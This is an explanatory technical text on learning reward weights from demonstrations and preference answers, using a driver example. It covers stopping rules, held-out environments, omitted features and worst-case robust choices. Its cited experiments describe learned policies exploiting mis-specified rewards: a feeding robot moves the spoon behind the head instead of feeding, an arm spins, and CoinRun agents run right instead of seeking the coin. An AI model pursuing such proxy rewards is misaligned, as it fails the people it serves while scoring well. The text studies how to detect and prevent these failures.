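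A percentile estimated from samples can be too low by chance, so the rule uses a slightly higher one. With 1,000 independent samples, it takes roughly the 962nd smallest loss instead of the 950th. A 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile requires at least 59 samples, and more if successive samples resemble each other, as they usually do.

In a gridworld with 25 cells and four features, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was at least as high as the true loss in almost every environment. Trinh and colleagues also describe two simpler stopping rules. Under one, the robot stops when the best policy has not changed for several demonstrations. Under the other, it stops when the policy reproduces demonstrations that the robot set aside.

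When the features are nearly collinear, both simple rules would stop too early, because almost any split of the weight between time and clearance leads the robot to choose the ring road. The percentile rule would also stop too early if the robot calculated the losses in the first town, where a wrong split causes almost no loss. The robot therefore has to calculate the losses in the towns where the policy will drive, which takes one planning run for each combination of sampled weights and town.

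If the policy will only drive in the first town, 100 trips there may well be enough. Trinh and colleagues also offer a less demanding criterion, which is to stop once the learned policy is very likely to beat an existing one by a chosen margin. That may be all a developer needs to know before replacing a cautious hand-written policy.

A researcher who checks after every batch and stops at the first satisfactory 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. The confidence bound of Villin and colleagues allows repeated checks because it holds simultaneously for every round after the first phase, but its constants are too large for most projects. A simpler precaution is to fix a few checking points in advance.

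### Testing on a held-out environment

All of these calculations use the fitted model. Testing the model against new behaviour is more demanding, provided the test uses situations where the features don't vary together.

Suppose the true weights are 1 and 1 but the estimate is 2 and 0. By the quadratic approximation, the predicted and actual average features would differ by two standard errors after about 200 new trips in the first town. In the third town, this would take only one or two trips, so ten trips there make a thorough test.

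The researcher should simulate the learned policy in the held-out town and write down the predicted averages before recording any trips there. If the test succeeds, the ten trips are worth adding to the data because they provide about 20 units of information along the weak direction. If it fails and the researcher changes the model, testing the new model fairly requires another town.

Success in the training environments is much weaker evidence. In the two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, even a reward with its sign reversed passed that test. Testing on held-out training data doesn't help either, because the features have the same correlation there too.

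*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how large the gap can be. The researchers trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. A known reward generated the answers, and the networks' inputs included everything that reward depended on. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true one.

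| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not in the policy training. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, where signed and absolute distance agree, so the learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. Signed distance becomes negative behind the head, so moving the spoon there scored higher than feeding the person. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin, because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

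Removing irrelevant features helped a lot in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading measure came from a relevant feature. Penalising policies that strayed from the training data made performance worse. Validation accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward, since some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

Reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

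### A precise weight that is wrong

If the researcher forgets to measure a feature, the estimated weights can be wrong even when the data are varied, and the variety can make those wrong weights look certain. Suppose the driver also likes smooth road surfaces, and the true weights on time, clearance and smoothness are all 1. The researcher records only time and clearance, in two new towns where these are uncorrelated. The fast roads in the northern town are new and smooth, while many of the fast streets in the southern town are cobbled. Smoothness has a variance of one and is unrelated to clearance.

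The weight on time absorbs part of the weight on smoothness. The error is the weight on smoothness multiplied by its correlation with time saved. (With other variances, the correlation becomes a regression slope. The result is exact if the features of the available routes are normally distributed, and approximate otherwise.)

| Data | Correlation of smoothness with time saved | Estimated weight on time | Standard error |
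|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trips in the north | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 200 trips in the south | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| All 400 trips | – | 1.2 | 0.05 |

The pooled estimate has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.3, which excludes the true value. More trips in the same proportions would narrow the interval but leave it centered around 1.2. With 350 trips in the north and 50 in the south, the estimate would be 1.65, with the same standard error of 0.05.

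The problem shows up in the separate fits, which differ by 1.2. That is 12 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors. To check all the weights at once, the researcher can add up the log-likelihoods of the separate fits, subtract that of the joint fit, and double the result. Here the result would be about 146. If one set of weights fit both towns, it would average 2, the number of extra weights in the separate fits, and exceed 6 about once in 20 times.

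Suppose the policy then drives in a town where smoothness and time saved have a correlation of −0.8. The driver would behave there as if the weight on time were 0.2, not 1.2. A policy trained on the pooled weights would lose 0.68 units per trip. With the best possible weights on the two recorded features, it would still lose 0.18, and only a reward that includes smoothness could reduce the loss further.

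An omitted feature raises the estimated weight of a listed feature if the driver likes the omitted feature and the two rise together, or if the driver dislikes it and they move in opposite directions. In the other two cases, it lowers the weight. To find the missing feature, the researcher can look at the trips to which the model assigns the lowest probability, or ask the driver about them. If adding a candidate feature makes the separate fits agree, it is probably the missing one. If nobody can measure the feature, the researcher can look for environments where it varies independently of the listed ones, since it then biases none of their weights.

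Tien and colleagues tested a version of this problem by hiding the food from the reward model in the feeding task, and the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The learned reward put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task.

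### When the separate fits cannot disagree

The comparison works for the northern and southern towns because each town determines both weights. It is much less useful for the earlier pair, with correlations of 0.99 and −0.99, because the first town determines the sum of the weights and the second determines their difference, which leaves almost nothing on which the two fits could conflict.

Suppose the researcher records 50 trips in each of those towns. Smoothness has a correlation of 0.8 with both listed features in the first town and zero with both in the second. The joint fit gives both weights as 1.4, each with a standard error of 0.10, although both true values are 1. The test number would average about 2.2 instead of 2, so the researcher would almost certainly miss the error.

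Data that are only just enough to determine the weights therefore cannot be used to test the model. A researcher should plan for at least one more environment than the weights require, and check that the extra one covers the weakly determined direction. For these two towns, a few dozen trips in a town with uncorrelated features would be enough, if smoothness is correlated differently there.

### Wrong assumptions about consistency

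If a driver is equally careless everywhere, but more careless than the model assumes, all the estimated weights are too small by the same factor. The error matters mainly when the learned reward is added to a known one, such as a payment for an errand, because the two are then on different scales. It also gives a policy the wrong amount of randomness. If weights of 1 and 1 are both 20% too large, this loses about 0.08 units per trip in the first town.

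A change in consistency from one environment to another is more serious. Suppose the true weights are 1.5 for time and 0.5 for clearance, and the researcher again records 50 trips in each of the towns with correlations of 0.99 and −0.99. If the driver is half as consistent in the second town, perhaps because it is unfamiliar, the estimated difference between the weights is halved, and the joint fit gives about 1.25 and 0.75. If the driver is instead half as consistent in the first town, the estimated sum is halved, and the fit gives about 1 and 0, so the driver seems not to care about pedestrians.

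When each town determines both weights, a difference in consistency between the towns makes the separate fits differ by a common factor, whereas an omitted feature usually changes some weights more than others. Estimating a consistency parameter for each environment, with one fixed at 1, corrects for this difference. That requires some choices with the same trade-off in every environment, and these two towns provide hardly any.

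Occasional slips have a different effect, because they shrink the estimates of large gaps proportionally more than those of small ones. If a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, a route worth four more units wins only 89% of comparisons instead of 98%. The usual model then estimates the gap as 2.0 units instead of 4, but it would estimate a gap of 0.5 as 0.4. Weights estimated from lopsided questions therefore shrink more than those estimated from close ones, which distorts their ratio. Including a slip rate in the model corrects this.

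In experiments by Tien and colleagues, imperfect answers made the learned policies much worse, while accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. On the training data, some rewards learned from imperfect answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers, but they were further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached.

### Preferences that change with context

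Suppose the driver has weights of 3 for time and 1 for clearance on workdays, and 1 and 1 at weekends. The researcher records workday trips in the first town and weekend trips in the town with a correlation of −0.99. The workday trips show that the weights add up to 4, and the weekend trips show that they are equal. The joint fit therefore gives 2 and 2. The estimated weight on clearance is twice its true value, even though the true value is 1 every day.

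The direction of the error depends on which combination of weights each context provides information about. To avoid the error, the researcher should record both workday and weekend trips in both towns. If the estimated weights differ between workdays and weekends in the same town, with the same routes available, the driver's priorities have probably changed, because an omitted feature of the roads would affect both sets of trips in much the same way. Traffic is an exception if it changes which routes are fast. If the priorities have changed, the model can include time saved on workdays as an extra feature, which adds one more weight to estimate.

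### Answers that differ from actions

Answers about hypothetical routes can be biased, as in the transport surveys, and ordinary trips may not reveal the bias. If the driver claims to be more careful around pedestrians than they actually are in traffic, the weight on clearance will be too high relative to the weight on time.

Suppose the answers shift the estimated difference between the weights, scaled to unit length, by 0.5. The driver's 100 trips in the first town estimate this difference with a standard error of 1.0, which is too large to reveal the shift. Ten real trips in the third town would reduce the standard error to about 0.22, making the shift roughly two standard errors. If the answers and the real trips disagree, the researcher can give the answers their own consistency parameter and, if that is not enough, use the real trips to estimate the shift. Adding more questions would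 make the estimate more precise without removing the shift.

A question that names a feature, like the robot's request about the laptop, can also act as a hint, which probably raises that feature's weight. Asking about the same routes without naming the feature would show how large the effect is.

### Acting cautiously when ambiguity remains

Sometimes data collection has to stop while several sets of weights still fit the data. Most methods then pick one set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping all of them and choosing the action, policy or prediction with the smallest worst-case loss across them.

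For example, suppose the driver's weights for time and clearance could be any two non-negative numbers that add up to 2. The best single estimate is 1.5 for time and 0.5 for clearance. A new town has three routes, and the table gives the reward of each.

| Route (time saved, clearance) | Weights 2 and 0 | Weights 1.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0 and 2 | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
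| Lane (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Avenue (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The estimate favours the street by 0.1, but the street could be two units worse than the lane. The cautious choice is the avenue, which is never more than 0.6 worse than the best route. Without the avenue, the most cautious policy would choose between the street and the lane at random, and its expected loss could be as high as one unit. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a particular purpose. If it is too large, the researcher needs more data, since no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

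The Rob-ReL algorithm handles the simpler task of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It searches the rewards that fit the data for the largest and smallest differences between the two policies. The midpoint of these two values is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is half the gap between them. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, so they are practical to solve.

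In a small road example, a simulated person valued three kinds of object along the way, and the true difference in value between two policies was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, this difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy the person preferred.

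Choosing a whole policy this way is harder to compute and can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which amounts to planning with the average of those rewards. This average depends on how likely each reward was assumed to be before the demonstrations. They show that the usual assumption, that every reward within fixed limits is equally likely, favours some demonstrator policies over others. Their alternative treats all the relevant policies equally and gives a formula for the average reward. But this equal treatment applies to the environment of the demonstrations and may not carry over to a new one.

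When features are nearly collinear, the data barely constrain how to split the weight between them, so the average mostly reflects the starting assumption. The worst-case choice also depends on an assumption about which weights are possible. If the example allowed only weight pairs from (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0), the street would be the safest route.

Neither approach protects against an error in the model. If the researcher has omitted smoothness, the true reward is not in the set, and a narrow range of possible losses may be as misleading as a narrow interval. The cautious choice is therefore most useful after the separate fits agree and the model has passed the held-out test.
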